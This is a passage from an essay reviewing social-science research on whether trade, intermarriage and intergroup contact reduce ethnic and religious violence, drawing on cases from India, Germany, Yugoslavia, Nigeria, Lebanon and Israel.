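| Average Muslim share of population, 1901 | 32% | 19% | 30% |

The ports were also poorer than the other towns, and researchers usually associate poverty and mixed populations with more violence. After Jha adjusted for geography and medieval history, the ports had about one-fifth as many riots as similar towns and were around 25 percentage points less likely to have had any. Between 1950 and 1995 they were still about half as prone to riots.

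The contrast between the ports and other harbour towns is weaker than the averages suggest. Six of the 59 ports had a riot, compared with nine of the 53 other harbour towns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other harbour towns had 49 riots in total, but Jha's reported standard deviation implies that at least 33 were in one town. The evidence that the ports had fewer riots therefore depends heavily on his adjusted comparisons, most of which use 248 towns with complete records.

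Muslim merchants might have chosen to trade in towns that were already tolerant. To test this, Jha used medieval coastal inlets, which sheltered ships from storms. An inlet made a town more likely to become a port, but presumably did not make its people more tolerant. Estimates based only on these inlets also suggested that trade reduced riots, but most were imprecise.

Monsoon rains gradually filled some harbours with silt, and by 1901 ships could no longer reach 13 of the medieval ports. These towns still had about the same reduction in riots as medieval ports in general. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than other towns. Modern shipping and life in a port therefore don't seem to explain the result. Trade alone does not explain it either. Towns on inland routes, where Hindus could copy Muslim networks, tended to have more riots than similar towns. So did towns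 where the Mughal rulers had set up mints and Hindus and Muslims probably competed for patronage.

Peace outlasted the original trade by at least two centuries, but some of the dependence survived in other forms. The Bohras, descendants of Gujarati Hindus who converted to Islam in the eleventh century, still tend to run shops in trades that caste Hindus avoid, such as hardware and leather. Their religious leader can decide what members sell, and refused a Mombasa shopkeeper's request to switch from hardware to food. Bohras also pay for clinics that serve people outside the community. In 2005, Muslims made up around 18% of the population of towns that had been medieval ports, but nearly 40% of the small traders. A retired grocer whose son takes over her shop still has a stake in the farmer who supplies it, and something similar seems to have happened in these towns.

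Jha also found signs of trust. In a 2005 survey, Muslims in districts centred on medieval ports were seven percentage points less likely than Muslims in other towns to report serious conflict near their homes. Muslims in the port districts were also as likely as non-Muslims to have their children vaccinated against polio. In other towns Muslims were less likely than non-Muslims to do so, partly because of a rumour that the vaccine was a way to sterilise boys.

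Trust in one community does not always extend to the wider group it belongs to, however. A Bohra in the port of Surat told Jha in 2007 about trying to rent a flat in a mostly non-Muslim area. The people there refused when they heard that the applicant was Muslim, then changed their minds when they learned that the applicant was a Bohra. Centuries of trade had apparently led them to trust Bohras, though they were still prejudiced against other Muslims.

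### When neighbours learn the same trade

In medieval Germany, the Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend money at interest but let Jews do so at moderate rates. Jews were also more literate than their neighbours, and lending became their main occupation. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestant towns tolerated Christian moneylenders and promoted schooling, whereas Catholic towns kept the ban. Protestants could replace Jews as lenders, so Jha's theory implies that hostility towards Jews should have grown in Protestant towns relative to Catholic ones. Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, found that it did.

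The main analysis covers 1,298 cities from 1300 to 1700. A century counts as violent for a city if Christians killed or expelled Jews there, which happened in 13% of city-centuries. Before the Reformation, such attacks were more common in the cities that later stayed Catholic. Attacks then became rarer in Catholic cities, but in the sixteenth century they became more common in Protestant ones. The Reformation raised the risk of an attack in a Protestant city by 5.2 percentage points relative to a Catholic city.

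Becker and Pascali also looked for changes in attitudes in the titles of 88,457 books that German printers published between 1450 and 1600. They trained a program to recognise anti-Jewish titles from the words in known examples. The number of such books rose about fourfold in Protestant cities relative to Catholic ones. Protestant cities were printing more books of every kind, but the share with anti-Jewish titles also rose by about 0.3 percentage points relative to Catholic cities, compared with an average share of only 0.3%.

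Religious hatred could also have caused the rise in attacks. Martin Luther wrote a pamphlet urging rulers to burn synagogues and expel the Jews, and his followers might have become more hostile whatever their Jewish neighbours did for a living. Becker and Pascali therefore compared Protestant cities with one another. The rise in attacks was about four times as large in cities that had specialised in trade before the Reformation, where merchants needed credit, as in other Protestant cities. The shift in attacks towards Protestant areas also occurred largely in cities where Jews had been moneylenders. These findings fit the competition account better than a general increase in religious hatred. But Becker and Pascali concede that Luther's readers may have directed their anger at those cities because his pamphlet also attacked moneylending.

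If the competition account is right, tolerance in Germany did not last once Jews and their neighbours stopped doing complementary work. India probably differed partly because it was mainly European shippers who took over the minority's work there, whereas in Germany the Jews' own neighbours did. In some Indian ports, Hindu custom discouraged local Hindus from becoming rivals by making outcasts of those who sailed overseas. German towns had also done a poor job of sharing the gains from lending. Jews often paid rulers for protection, so a ruler could profit from allowing occasional violence and then charging more to prevent it.

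### When nobody can count on next year

Neighbours sometimes attack a minority whose work they still need. Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, studied anti-Jewish pogroms between 1800 and 1927 in the Pale of Settlement, the western part of the Russian Empire to which the state largely confined Jews. Many Jews there were middlemen who lent money to peasants or traded grain, work that complemented that of the majority.

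Most of the pogroms came in three waves, each when poor harvests and high grain prices coincided with political turmoil, such as the assassination of Alexander II in 1881 or the revolutions of 1917. The famine of 1891 was the worst in the empire during this period, but it came at a time of political stability and did not lead to a wave of pogroms. This counts against the theory that people simply blame a minority for every misfortune.

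Grosfeld and colleagues favor an explanation based on debt. In a bad year without political turmoil, a lender would let a peasant repay later or forgive part of the loan, because both expected to do business again. During a revolution or an invasion, a peasant could not credibly promise to repay next year, so the lender demanded the money at once. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is worthwhile only if another round is likely enough. Political turmoil can make future dealings too unlikely to sustain lenders' restraint, even when each side still needs the other's services.

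Grosfeld and colleagues divided the Pale into a grid of cells about 55 kilometres from north to south. The chance of a pogrom in an average cell in an average year was 0.5%. When a local crop failure coincided with high grain prices and political turmoil, the estimated chance was about zero where no lenders and few grain traders were Jewish, and 12.5% where all lenders and grain traders were Jewish. A large Jewish presence in other occupations did not increase the risk.

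Jews might have been more likely to become lenders in places that were already hostile to them. Grosfeld and colleagues checked this using records of violence before 1800 and concluded that it was unlikely to explain the pattern. They also cite a finding by Jedwab and colleagues that during the Black Death, when people across western Europe blamed Jews for the plague, towns that relied on Jewish lenders and traders tended to spare them. The same dependence can therefore protect a minority in one crisis and endanger it in another. The outcome may depend on whether people still find the minority's services useful during the crisis or owe it debts they cannot pay.

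Jha's theory allows for such attacks, since he expects complementarity to fail when people stop valuing the future and have no peaceful way to share the gains. But both studies measure violence, so neither can show whether peasants felt any affection for their lenders in peaceful years.

### A few shares before an election

Historians cannot assign trade to towns at random, but Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo randomly assigned a small economic stake to individuals. *Valuing Peace* (2019) reports their experiment with about 1,350 Jewish Israelis before the 2015 national election. They gave most participants financial assets from Israel or the Palestinian Authority and encouraged them to trade these for up to seven weeks, but sent no political messages. The remaining participants served as a comparison group.

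People given assets were about four to six percentage points more likely to vote for left-wing parties, which were more supportive of the peace process. They also became less opposed to concessions for peace and more aware of the economic risks of conflict. Palestinian assets had about the same effect as Israeli ones. This fits better with people learning that conflict harms the economy, including their own side's, than with people coming to care about Palestinians. If owning part of a Palestinian company had made participants care about Palestinians, the Palestinian assets should have had more effect.

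This is the strongest causal evidence in this area because participants received their stakes at random. Jha and Shayo also found that direct financial incentives did not explain the change in votes, since one vote could hardly affect share prices. But participants never had to deal with a Palestinian, and a person can support peace for reasons that have nothing to do with the people on the other side.

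### Trade between states

Governments also have to decide whether a dispute is worth the trade they would lose by fighting. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, argued that this depends on how easily each country could replace the other as a trading partner. If a country buys most of its grain from one neighbour, a war between them could cut off most of its supply, so its government has reason to make concessions. If it buys grain from ten countries, it can fight one of them and still buy from the other nine.

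Using data on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found that two countries that traded more with each other were less likely to let a dispute escalate into military conflict. Countries that traded more with the rest of the world were more likely to let one escalate. Total trade can therefore grow while peace between two particular neighbours becomes less secure. Similarly, in models of friendship, a partner who is easy to replace is less worth protecting.

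The finding also limits how far Montesquieu's argument extends to globalisation, since a treaty that opens a country to the whole world may make it less dependent on any one rival. But countries choose their trading partners and may trade less when they expect a war. The researchers tried to correct for this, which is harder to do with states than with voters.

### Fairness to strangers

People can live in peace without being generous to each other. Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested whether markets make people more generous by running experiments in 15 societies, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to a town in rural Missouri (*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, 2010). They measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that was bought rather than hunted, gathered or grown.

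People from societies with different levels of market integration played the dictator game and two similar games in which someone could punish a selfish division. Those from more market-integrated societies offered their partners more. Henrich and colleagues suggest that regular exchange with strangers goes along with norms for treating them fairly, since a market works badly if everyone cheats people they will never see again.

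The strangers in these games were anonymous members of the participant's own community. The results therefore concern fairness beyond family and friends, and do not show whether someone who is fair to an unknown villager would be fair to an enemy. The societies also differed in many ways besides their markets, and people who had already learnt to trust strangers may have been quicker to set up markets.

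*Market Exposure and Human Morality* (Enke, 2023) covers many more societies, 943 preindustrial groups, but examines their folklore rather than their behaviour. Groups that used money and traded with other communities told more stories in which people help and trust each other, and in which moral rules apply to everyone, not only to one's own group. This is closer to the question of whether trade extends concern to outsiders. To test whether trade caused the difference, Enke compared neighbouring societies and used their distance from historical trade routes, which he treated as partly a matter of luck, but he describes the causal evidence as tentative. Stories about generosity to strangers also show what people admired, which may be very different from what they did.

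### Selling a mouse's life

Critics of markets have long suspected that buying and selling make people indifferent to the harm they cause. Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this with mice in *Morals and Markets* (2013). The mice were healthy but surplus to a laboratory, which would otherwise have killed them. A participant could save one or accept money and let it die. When people decided alone, 46% accepted €10. When a seller and a buyer bargained over a mouse's life, 72% of sellers agreed to let it die for €10 or less. In a market with many buyers and sellers, 76% of sellers did.

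This is an unusually direct measure of non-instrumental concern, because a mouse cannot return the favour. A market might weaken that concern by letting traders share the blame with a partner or see that others are willing to sell. But market participants also made the decision repeatedly, whereas people who decided alone made it once.

Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) reran the experiment and got the same result. They then added the missing comparison, in which people decided alone but repeatedly, and found no evidence that the market itself had eroded morals. Instead, repeating the choice seemed to make people more willing to accept the money. In the same year, Christoph Huber and colleagues pooled 45 experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, each designed by a different research team, with about 18,000 participants in total. On average, competition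 made behaviour slightly less moral, but the effect varied widely between designs.

Together, the retests suggest that a few rounds of trading do little harm to people's concern for a third party. They are weaker evidence about Montesquieu's hope, because the mouse was the thing for sale rather than a trading partner. An experiment to test that hope would have people from two hostile groups trade for months, end the trade, and then give each person a chance to secretly help a former partner at their own expense.

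## Intermarriage and mixed communities

Marriage ties between groups are harder to end than trading ties, because traders can change partners but two families that share a grandchild both remain related to her even if they stop speaking to each other. Anthropologists have long seen marriage between groups as a way of making peace. In 1889 Edward Tylor argued that early peoples had faced a choice between "marrying-out and being killed out". A clan that exchanged daughters with its neighbours gained in-laws who might defend it, whereas one that kept its daughters to itself had no allies. Claude Lévi-Strauss developed the idea in *The Elementary Structures of Kinship* (1949), arguing that the incest taboo obliges families to give their daughters and sisters to other families and to depend on those families for wives.

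Tylor and Lévi-Strauss had in mind small societies in which custom requires nearly everyone to marry outside their own group. Modern ethnic groups can number millions, and often only a small minority does so. For intermarriage to improve relations between groups that large, each mixed marriage has to affect many people besides the couple.

### How a marriage could affect people outside it

If Jelena, a Serb, marries Ivan, a Croat, and they have a daughter, all four grandparents have a stake in the same child. Nobody can replace a grandchild, so on Barclay's account this stake should last. But it extends only to the girl and the people who raise her, so Jelena's father can adore his granddaughter and still vote for a party that wants to drive out the Croats.

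The marriage also creates obligations between in-laws, who go to each other's weddings and funerals, lend money and look after children. They share goals and cannot easily avoid each other, so a bad first impression has time to improve. However, Jelena's parents may refuse to see the couple. Or Jelena may become a Catholic and bring up her daughter as a Croat, in which case the marriage has moved one person from one group to the other and may have done little to connect the two.

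Most of the people a mixed marriage could affect will only hear about it. In 1997 the psychologists Stephen Wright, Arthur Aron and two colleagues proposed the extended contact hypothesis, that people's attitudes to an outgroup improve when they know that members of their own group have friends in it. Jelena's great-uncle, who has never spoken to a Croat, learns from her marriage to one that a Croat can be a good husband and that his own family accepts him. He also avoids an awkward first meeting, which matters if anxiety is one of the main obstacles to better relations.

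Zhou, Page-Gould and colleagues (2019) pooled 115 studies in *The Extended Contact Hypothesis* and found a correlation of 0.25 (about 0.52σ) between extended contact and positive attitudes. People whose friends have outgroup friends often have outgroup friends themselves, and controlling for these direct friendships reduced the correlation to 0.17 (about 0.35σ), a little below the average for direct contact in Pettigrew and Tropp's analysis.

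The correlation was stronger for perceived than for actual extended contact. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that perception matters, but people who already like an outgroup may also be quicker to notice, or assume, that their friends like it too. Evaluations of contact programmes are less open to this objection, because organisers arrange the contact. *Can We Really Reduce Ethnic Prejudice Outside the Lab* pooled such evaluations and found that indirect contact programmes, whether extended or virtual, also improved ethnic attitudes.

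The hypothesis is about friends. A relative's marriage to someone from another group could improve attitudes more than a friendship does, because it is a more serious commitment, but it could also worsen them. A man who doesn't mind his niece having Croatian friends may be furious when she marries a Croat.

### How common mixed marriages were in Yugoslavia

When Yugoslavia broke up in 1991, journalists often described a country full of mixed families. The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of Mixed Families Caught in Yugoslavia’s Bitter Ethnic Divide* profiled Milan Miric, a Serb who had grown up in Croatia and married a Croat. When they married, his family's only real concern was that the bride was two years older than he was. If such marriages were common, the country's collapse into war would suggest that marriage ties offer little protection against it.

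*Where East Meets West* (Botev, 1994) checked this picture against official marriage registrations from 1962 to 1989 and concluded that it was exaggerated. About 13% of marriages were mixed, with no clear rise over the period. By comparison, over 20% were mixed in the United States in 1980, among American-born couples in which the wife was in her first marriage, and over 30% in Canada in the early 1970s.

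| Republic or province | Mixed marriages, 1962–64 | 1980–82 | 1987–89 | If people had ignored ethnicity, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vojvodina | 22.5% | 27.6% | 28.4% | 65% |
| Croatia | 15.8% | 17.1% | 17.4% | 41% |
| Montenegro | 17.9% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 50% |
| Slovenia | 7.7% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 18% |
| Bosnia-Herzegovina | 11.4% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 70% |
| Serbia without its provinces | 8.5% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 27% |
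| Macedonia | 13.5% | 8.2% | 7.8% | 51% |
| Kosovo | 9.4% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 38% |

The last column shows the chance that two people picked at random from the republic belong to different groups. It equals 1 minus the sum of the groups' squared shares in the 1981 census figures that Botev reproduces. In Bosnia, where 39.5% of people were Muslims, 32% Serbs and 18.4% Croats, this comes to about 70%, while the actual rate of intermarriage was 12%. Many villages had only one ethnic group, so part of the gap reflects where people lived rather than whom they wanted to marry.

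Botev used a statistical model to separate people's preferences from the sizes of their groups. Depending on the republic, Serbs were between 2 and 8.5 times as likely to marry within their group as if they had chosen at random, and Albanians between 60 and 269 times. Serbs and Croats were more closed to intermarriage in Bosnia than in most other republics. Vojvodina's high rate of intermarriage seemed to come mainly from its many small groups, whose members had few potential spouses in their own group. Botev nevertheless speculated that these marriages had helped to keep Vojvodina peaceful, since a marriage can link two families even if the couple had few alternatives.

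The registrations also depend on what people chose to call themselves. Botev mentions five brothers in Macedonia, of whom two identified as Macedonians, two as Bulgarians and one as either a Serb or a Yugoslav. If all five married Macedonian women, the statistics would show three mixed marriages. He thought such cases too rare to affect the results much.

Both the journalists and Botev may have been right in a sense. Srdjan Bogosavljevic, a former head of the statistics office, told IPS that it was hard to find anyone without a relative in a mixed marriage. If mixed marriages were spread evenly, at a rate of 13%, someone with 20 married couples among their relatives would have a 94% chance of at least one mixed couple (1 − 0.87²⁰). They were spread unevenly, so the true figure was lower, especially in Kosovo. Still, a large share of Yugoslavs must have had extended contact through their families,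 and it was not enough to prevent the war.

### Did marriage ties follow the lines of peace?

National averages are a poor guide to intermarriage in the places where people fought. In *Reaction to the Special Issue of AEER*, Gagnon criticizes an article by Botev and a co-author for using them this way. In Serbia without its provinces, where 15% of people were not Serbs, 9.8% of marriages were mixed. Gagnon calls this two-thirds of the possible maximum, but it was about a third. Among 100 couples there would be 30 non-Serbs, and if each married a Serb, 30 of the 100 marriages would be mixed.

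Gagnon's local figures are harder to dismiss. About 30% of the Serbs who married in Croatia in the 1980s took Croatian spouses. Since 30% of Croatia's Serbs lived in places with a Serb majority, where they were less likely to marry out, he infers that almost half of those who married in the mixed region of Slavonia did so. These figures imply a rate of at most 43% for Serbs outside the Serb-majority areas, though the rate in Slavonia could have been different. But even 30% is high, and according to Gagnon the fighting was worst in Slavonia. In the Sarajevo region, which also suffered badly, a quarter of marriages were mixed. He argues that outsiders deliberately targeted these regions with violence because people there got on.

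The 1981 Yugoslav census fits Tylor's view better. About 15% of married Montenegrins had a Serbian spouse, compared with 4% of Croats, 1.1% of Muslims and 0.4% of Albanians. Montenegro initially stayed in a federation with Serbia, while the other three groups all fought Serbs in the following two decades. But this compares only four groups, and Montenegrins also shared a religion and a language with Serbs, which could explain both the marriages and the peace.

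Hammel, Mason and Stevanovic found that ethnic diversity rose and segregation fell in most regions of Yugoslavia between 1961 and 1991, the opposite of what one would expect if the groups had been drifting apart. They think their results support explanations of the country's collapse based on economic crisis, competition between regions and failures at the top of government. If they are right, how common intermarriage was had little to do with why the war began.

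### People who called themselves Yugoslavs

Mixed communities might also change which group people think they belong to, as the common ingroup identity model predicts. The Yugoslav census let people give their nationality as "Yugoslav" instead of Serb, Croat or Slovene. Kukić's *The Last Yugoslavs* (2019) used the 1991 census to test whether people in ethnically mixed municipalities were more likely to choose "Yugoslav".

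Open-minded people may have moved to mixed towns, so Kukić needed a source of diversity unrelated to modern attitudes. He used the shifting borders of the Habsburg, Ottoman and Venetian empires between the fifteenth and nineteenth centuries, which had moved populations long before anyone could feel Yugoslav. He estimated that average diversity, compared with complete uniformity, raised a municipality's share of self-declared Yugoslavs by 3.6 percentage points, a large effect given that the average share was only 2.7%.

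Diversity seems to have encouraged Yugoslav identity through intermarriage. In the 109 Bosnian municipalities for which Kukić had data, diversity no longer predicted Yugoslav identity once he controlled for intermarriage. In another analysis, intermarriage accounted for close to 60% of the effect. But he could not tell whether the additional people who identified as Yugoslav were the couples, their children or others. For each 10-point rise in the share of married people with a spouse from another group, the share of Yugoslavs rose by about 3.5 points, an increase small enough that the couples and their children could account for all of it. Jelena's daughter, for example, may have called herself a Yugoslav because neither "Serb" nor "Croat" quite described her, without any change in her great-uncle's opinions.

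Kukić also found that Bosnian municipalities with more self-declared Yugoslavs lost a smaller share of their people in the 1992–1995 war. He doesn't claim that the identity saved lives, because people who felt Yugoslav may have fled the country.

### Many small groups or a few large ones

Two communities can both be diverse and yet be very different places to live. Suppose one village has ten groups, each with 10% of the people, and another has two groups of 50%. Economists distinguish fractionalisation, the chance that two random villagers belong to different groups, from polarisation, which is highest when two groups of equal size face each other. With *p* as each group's share, common measures are

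fractionalisation = 1 − Σ*p*²

polarisation = 4 × Σ*p*²(1 − *p*)

The village of ten groups scores 0.9 for fractionalisation and 0.36 for polarisation. The village of two scores 0.5 and 1.

Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues (2019), in *Unity in Diversity*, studied how ethnic mixing affects integration. In the 1980s the Indonesian government moved two million migrants from many ethnic groups into hundreds of new communities. The settlers had little say over who their neighbours were, so the programme works as a natural experiment. The researchers measured integration by whether people spoke the national language at home, whom they married and what they named their children.

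Communities with many small groups became more integrated, with more intermarriage. In communities with a few large groups, people became more attached to their own ethnicity and integration declined. The results for social capital, public goods and ethnic conflict were similar. A plausible explanation is that a villager whose group makes up a tenth of the population needs a common language for everyday trade and has few potential spouses in his own group. If his group is half the village, he can live almost entirely within it, and another large group may be a serious rival.

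Both effects were weaker where the groups lived in separate parts of the community, which suggests that they came from everyday encounters. Similarly, in the West Bengal camps, evenly split teams worked less well than teams with a small minority. In Bosnia, when Kukić considered both measures together, municipalities with higher polarisation had more war deaths and those with higher fractionalisation had fewer, though he warns that these associations are not causal.

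Bazzi and colleagues show that the mix of a community in Indonesia affects who marries whom. However, this does not establish Tylor's claim, because they do not show that the marriages then changed how anyone else felt.

### Finding the effect of the marriages themselves

Families that already get on are more likely to let their children marry each other, so intermarriage would correlate with good relations even if the marriages had no effect. City life can encourage both, because cities bring groups together and attract people who care less about tradition. Mirza Emirhafizovic, a Sarajevo academic, told RFE/RL that mass migration after the war had pushed Bosnia's mixed marriages towards the towns where some diversity remained. A researcher comparing Bosnian towns today might therefore conclude that mixed marriages had made some towns more tolerant, when the towns' existing tolerance had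 allowed the marriages to survive.

A convincing study would need something that changed who married whom but had no other effect on relations between the groups. Chance imbalances between the sexes are one candidate, because Botev notes that groups with too many men or women tend to marry out more. If the Hungarian families of one town happened to have far more sons than daughters for a few years, more of the sons would marry Serbs. Researchers could then compare the couples' cousins with similar people in towns where the numbers were balanced. They would have to check that competition for brides had not caused resentment, and they would need to measure secret gifts to strangers from the other group as well as attitudes. Kukić says he has no such source of variation for intermarriage, and Bazzi and colleagues do not meet this standard either.

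*A Network of Thrones* (2021), by Seth Benzell and Kevin Cooke, examines how kinship between European royal families affected war from 1495 to 1918. Many monarchs were related through someone else, such as a woman who was one king's sister and another's wife. When such a relative died for reasons unrelated to politics, the two rulers became less closely connected without either having chosen it. Wars between them became more frequent and longer after these deaths, as Tylor would have expected. Kinship did not guarantee peace, however, and George V and Wilhelm II were first cousins when their countries went to war in 1914.

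The same finding is some evidence against the idea that family ties led kings to care about each other for their own sake. If they had, the peace should have lasted after the relative who linked them died. It seems to have depended at least partly on a living relative who could plead with both sides or whom neither wanted to hurt.

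## Contact during and after violent conflict

Contact would be most valuable between people who fear or fight each other, but researchers have seldom tested it between such groups. Asimovic, Ditlmann and Samii (2024) report in *Estimating the effect of intergroup contact over years* that fewer than 3% of the studies in Pettigrew and Tropp's analysis involved groups in conflict. They also found that only 11 of the 129 samples pooled in *Can We Really Reduce Ethnic Prejudice Outside the Lab* came from conflict settings, and that none of the evaluations in those settings had assigned people at random. Since then, several teams have run randomised trials in places with recent or continuing violence.

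### Computer classes in a divided city

Kaduna, a Nigerian city of more than a million people, is divided by a river, with Muslims mostly to the north and Christians to the south. Much of this segregation followed riots between the two groups, the worst of which killed at least 1,295 people in February 2000. In *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, Scacco and Warren (2018) studied how contact affects ordinary residents of such a city. Volunteers for peace programmes may be unusually tolerant, so Scacco and Warren picked 849 men aged 18 to 25 at random from 16 poor neighbourhoods with a history of violence.

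They invited 549 of the men to a free computer course and kept the other 300 as a comparison group. They again assigned students at random, about a third to classes of their own religion and the rest to mixed classes. The course took four hours a week for 16 weeks, and each student shared a laptop with the same partner throughout. The teachers never mentioned prejudice or peace, so the students had little reason to guess what the researchers hoped to find. The students got on well, and 92% had been in touch with their partner since the course ended.

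Four to six weeks after the course, men from mixed classes were no less prejudiced than men from single-religion classes. They were no less likely to call members of the other religion arrogant or fanatical, and they reported no more empathy for them.

The men's behaviour was different. In each of ten rounds of a dictator game, a man received 100 naira (about 50 US cents) to divide with another participant, whose first name revealed his religion.

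| Group | Average gift to own religion | Average gift to other religion | Gap (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No course | ₦25.7 | ₦23.8 | ₦1.9 |
| Single-religion class | ₦31.6 | ₦26.2 | ₦5.4 |
| Mixed class | ₦29.9 | ₦28.3 | ₦1.7 |

Men from mixed classes favoured their own religion much less than men from single-religion classes did, but about as much as men who had taken no course. Scacco and Warren argue that spending months only with one's own group increases favouritism, and that mixed classes prevent this. The course made all the students more generous, perhaps because they felt lucky to have a place, but those in single-religion classes gave most of the extra money to people of their own religion.

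As in the Swiss experiment with gains and losses, the gap was smaller partly because the ingroup fared worse. Men from mixed classes gave about ₦2 more to members of the other religion than men from single-religion classes did, but also nearly ₦2 less to members of their own.

Some of the recipients were classmates. When Scacco and Warren counted only gifts to strangers, mixed classes still appeared to halve the discrimination, but the effect remained statistically significant only among Christians.

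### Suspected informants in Kandahar

Decades of war had driven many Afghans from their homes to the city of Kandahar, where locals often suspected them of working for the Taliban. Yang-Yang Zhou and Jason Lyall studied a vocational course that the aid organisation Mercy Corps ran there. It was part of a trial with 2,597 young people, just over half of whom lived in camps or informal housing. Locals and migrants attended in nearly equal numbers, met every day for three or six months and worked together on practical projects.

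In an interview with Leaver in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Zhou and Lyall said that locals who had taken a job-training course alongside migrants thought no better of migrants than locals who had not, either when the course ended or eight months later. The result was the same for men and women, for younger and older people, and for classes with few or many migrants. Zhou and Lyall suggest that in a war people may feel they need their biases to survive. They also point out that attitudes did not get worse, although training both groups for jobs could have made locals more afraid of competition.

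Briefer contact may do harm. In an experiment with day labourers in Kabul, reported in *Casual Contact and Ethnic Bias*, Condra and Linardi (2019) found that casual contact between ethnic groups could increase bias. The Boston commuters, who also encountered outsiders without doing anything with them, reacted similarly.

### Lebanese and Syrian children

Syrian refugees make up about a quarter of Lebanon's population. Many Lebanese remember the 29 years when Syria kept troops in their country. State schools teach Lebanese children in the morning and Syrian children in the afternoon, so the two groups can live side by side and hardly meet. Mousa, Naumann and Scacco worked with a charity that offers psychological support to vulnerable young people for their study *Intergroup Contact, Empathy Education, and Refugee-Native Integration* (2025). Their trial had 887 participants, typically about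 12 years old, and over half had no friend of the other nationality.

The children met for two hours a week over 12 weeks, in groups of about 11. The researchers randomly chose which groups would be mixed and which would be all-Lebanese or all-Syrian. Separately, they assigned each group to lessons on either empathy or health. The empathy lessons covered listening, understanding other people's feelings and making friends with different kinds of people, but did not discuss relations between Lebanese and Syrians.

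Being in a mixed group had little effect on prejudice. About a month after the programme, the researchers invited the children to a performance of the other nationality's dabke, a traditional dance. Children from mixed groups were 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to attend, and Lebanese children accounted for the entire difference. Lebanese children from mixed groups were also less likely to recommend the programme to others.

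The empathy lessons worked better on their own. They modestly reduced prejudice among both nationalities and made Lebanese children more likely to say refugees should be allowed to stay. But Lebanese children who had the empathy lessons in a mixed group reacted worse than those who had contact alone.

Perhaps 12 weeks together had satisfied the children's curiosity. This fits the finding that participants who had the most contact beforehand were the least likely to go to the dance, but it does not explain why only the Lebanese withdrew, or why empathy lessons made things worse. Mousa and colleagues suspect that members of a dominant group may feel accused, or fear for their status, when asked to sympathise with people their own side treats badly. They mention similar setbacks among Hindu participants in Indian youth camps and Jewish students at Israeli universities.

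These results are less secure than those from Kaduna. The researchers departed from their preregistered analysis in several ways and acknowledge that a sample of this size may exaggerate the effects. Skipping a dance performance is also a weak sign of indifference, since a child who stays at home might still help a Syrian classmate in trouble.

### Encounters between Israelis and Palestinians

Organisations have brought Israelis and Palestinians together for decades, but they disagree about what the participants should do. In *Does Contact Work in Protracted Asymmetrical Conflict?* (2011), the Israeli researcher Ifat Maoz distinguished four approaches. Some encounters emphasise what the two sides have in common and avoid politics, some give them a joint project, some confront the conflict and the inequality between the sides, and some have people tell their personal and family stories. All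 four have drawbacks. For example, participants who avoid politics may become friends without changing their views of the conflict, while those who argue about politics can end up more hostile than before.

The best-known programme is Seeds of Peace, a summer camp in Maine, USA. In *Befriending the Enemy* (2016), Juliana Schroeder and Jane Risen surveyed Israeli and Palestinian teenagers before the camp, just after it and about nine months later. Attitudes improved during the camp, and teenagers who had made a close friend from the other side tended to have warmer attitudes later. But friendly teenagers may make such friends more easily, and the study had no randomly chosen comparison group.

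A later study by Shannon White, Schroeder and Risen (2021), *When "Enemies" Become Close*, relied on the staff's assignment of campers to cabins, dining tables and discussion groups. Two campers were more likely to become close if they shared a group, and sharing one raised the likelihood proportionally more for pairs from opposite sides. The study is stronger evidence that organisers can create friendships between opposite sides than that these friendships change opinions of the other side.

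Asimovic and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a sports programme for Jewish and Arab-Palestinian children living in Israel. The children trained every week with a team from their own group. Five to eight times a season, two teams met and the coaches mixed the players. The researchers compared 138 children, some of whom had a place in the programme while others were on a waiting list. After a year they found no detectable effect on attitudes to the other group, or on children's readiness to object when their own side behaved aggressively.

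To study longer participation, the researchers combined the trial with surveys of 645 participants, some of whom had been in the programme for two or three years. They estimated how a ten-year-old's attitudes would develop if the child stayed until age twelve. But children who stay may differ from those who leave. If the 30 most hostile of 100 children drop out, the remaining 70 will seem friendlier even if nobody has changed. To allow for this, the researchers removed the corresponding share of the comparison group, once by dropping the most hostile children and once by dropping the least hostile, and checked whether the result held in both cases.

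The benefit held for Jewish boys, who became more willing to have Arab friends or neighbours the longer they took part. Arab-Palestinian children showed no comparable benefit. This reverses the Lebanese pattern, in which the dominant group reacted worst. The long-term estimates depend on the assumption that children in the trial resembled those in the surveys.

All these studies use data collected before the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, so they cannot show whether the friendships survived the war or whether new encounters could achieve as much after it.

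### Why some Indian cities had fewer riots

Encounter programmes reach few people, so the kind of contact that already exists in a city may matter more for preventing violence. In *Ethnic Conflict and Civic Life* (2002), the political scientist Ashutosh Varshney compared three pairs of Indian cities. The cities in each pair had similar proportions of Muslims, but one had frequent Hindu-Muslim riots and the other had few. For example, he paired riot-prone Aligarh with peaceful Calicut.

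Varshney distinguished everyday contact, such as visiting and eating together, from shared membership of formal associations, such as trade unions, business groups, political parties and sports clubs. Everyday contact was more common in Calicut, where 83% of Hindus and Muslims said they often ate together, but even in Aligarh 54% said so. The cities differed more in their formal associations, which connected the two communities much more in Calicut.

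Ashutosh Varshney argued that associations withstand a deliberate attempt to start a riot better than everyday contact between neighbours does. If a politician spreads a rumour that Muslims have killed a Hindu boy, a Hindu family that eats with its Muslim neighbours may not believe it, but cannot reach the thousands of people who do. A trade union with Hindu and Muslim members can ask those in the other neighbourhood what happened, tell the police and the newspapers, and keep its own members off the streets. Its officials also have a reason to act, because a riot would split the union. In a village everyone can hear the truth from someone they know, which may be why villages accounted for under 4% of deaths in India's Hindu-Muslim riots between 1950 and 1995.

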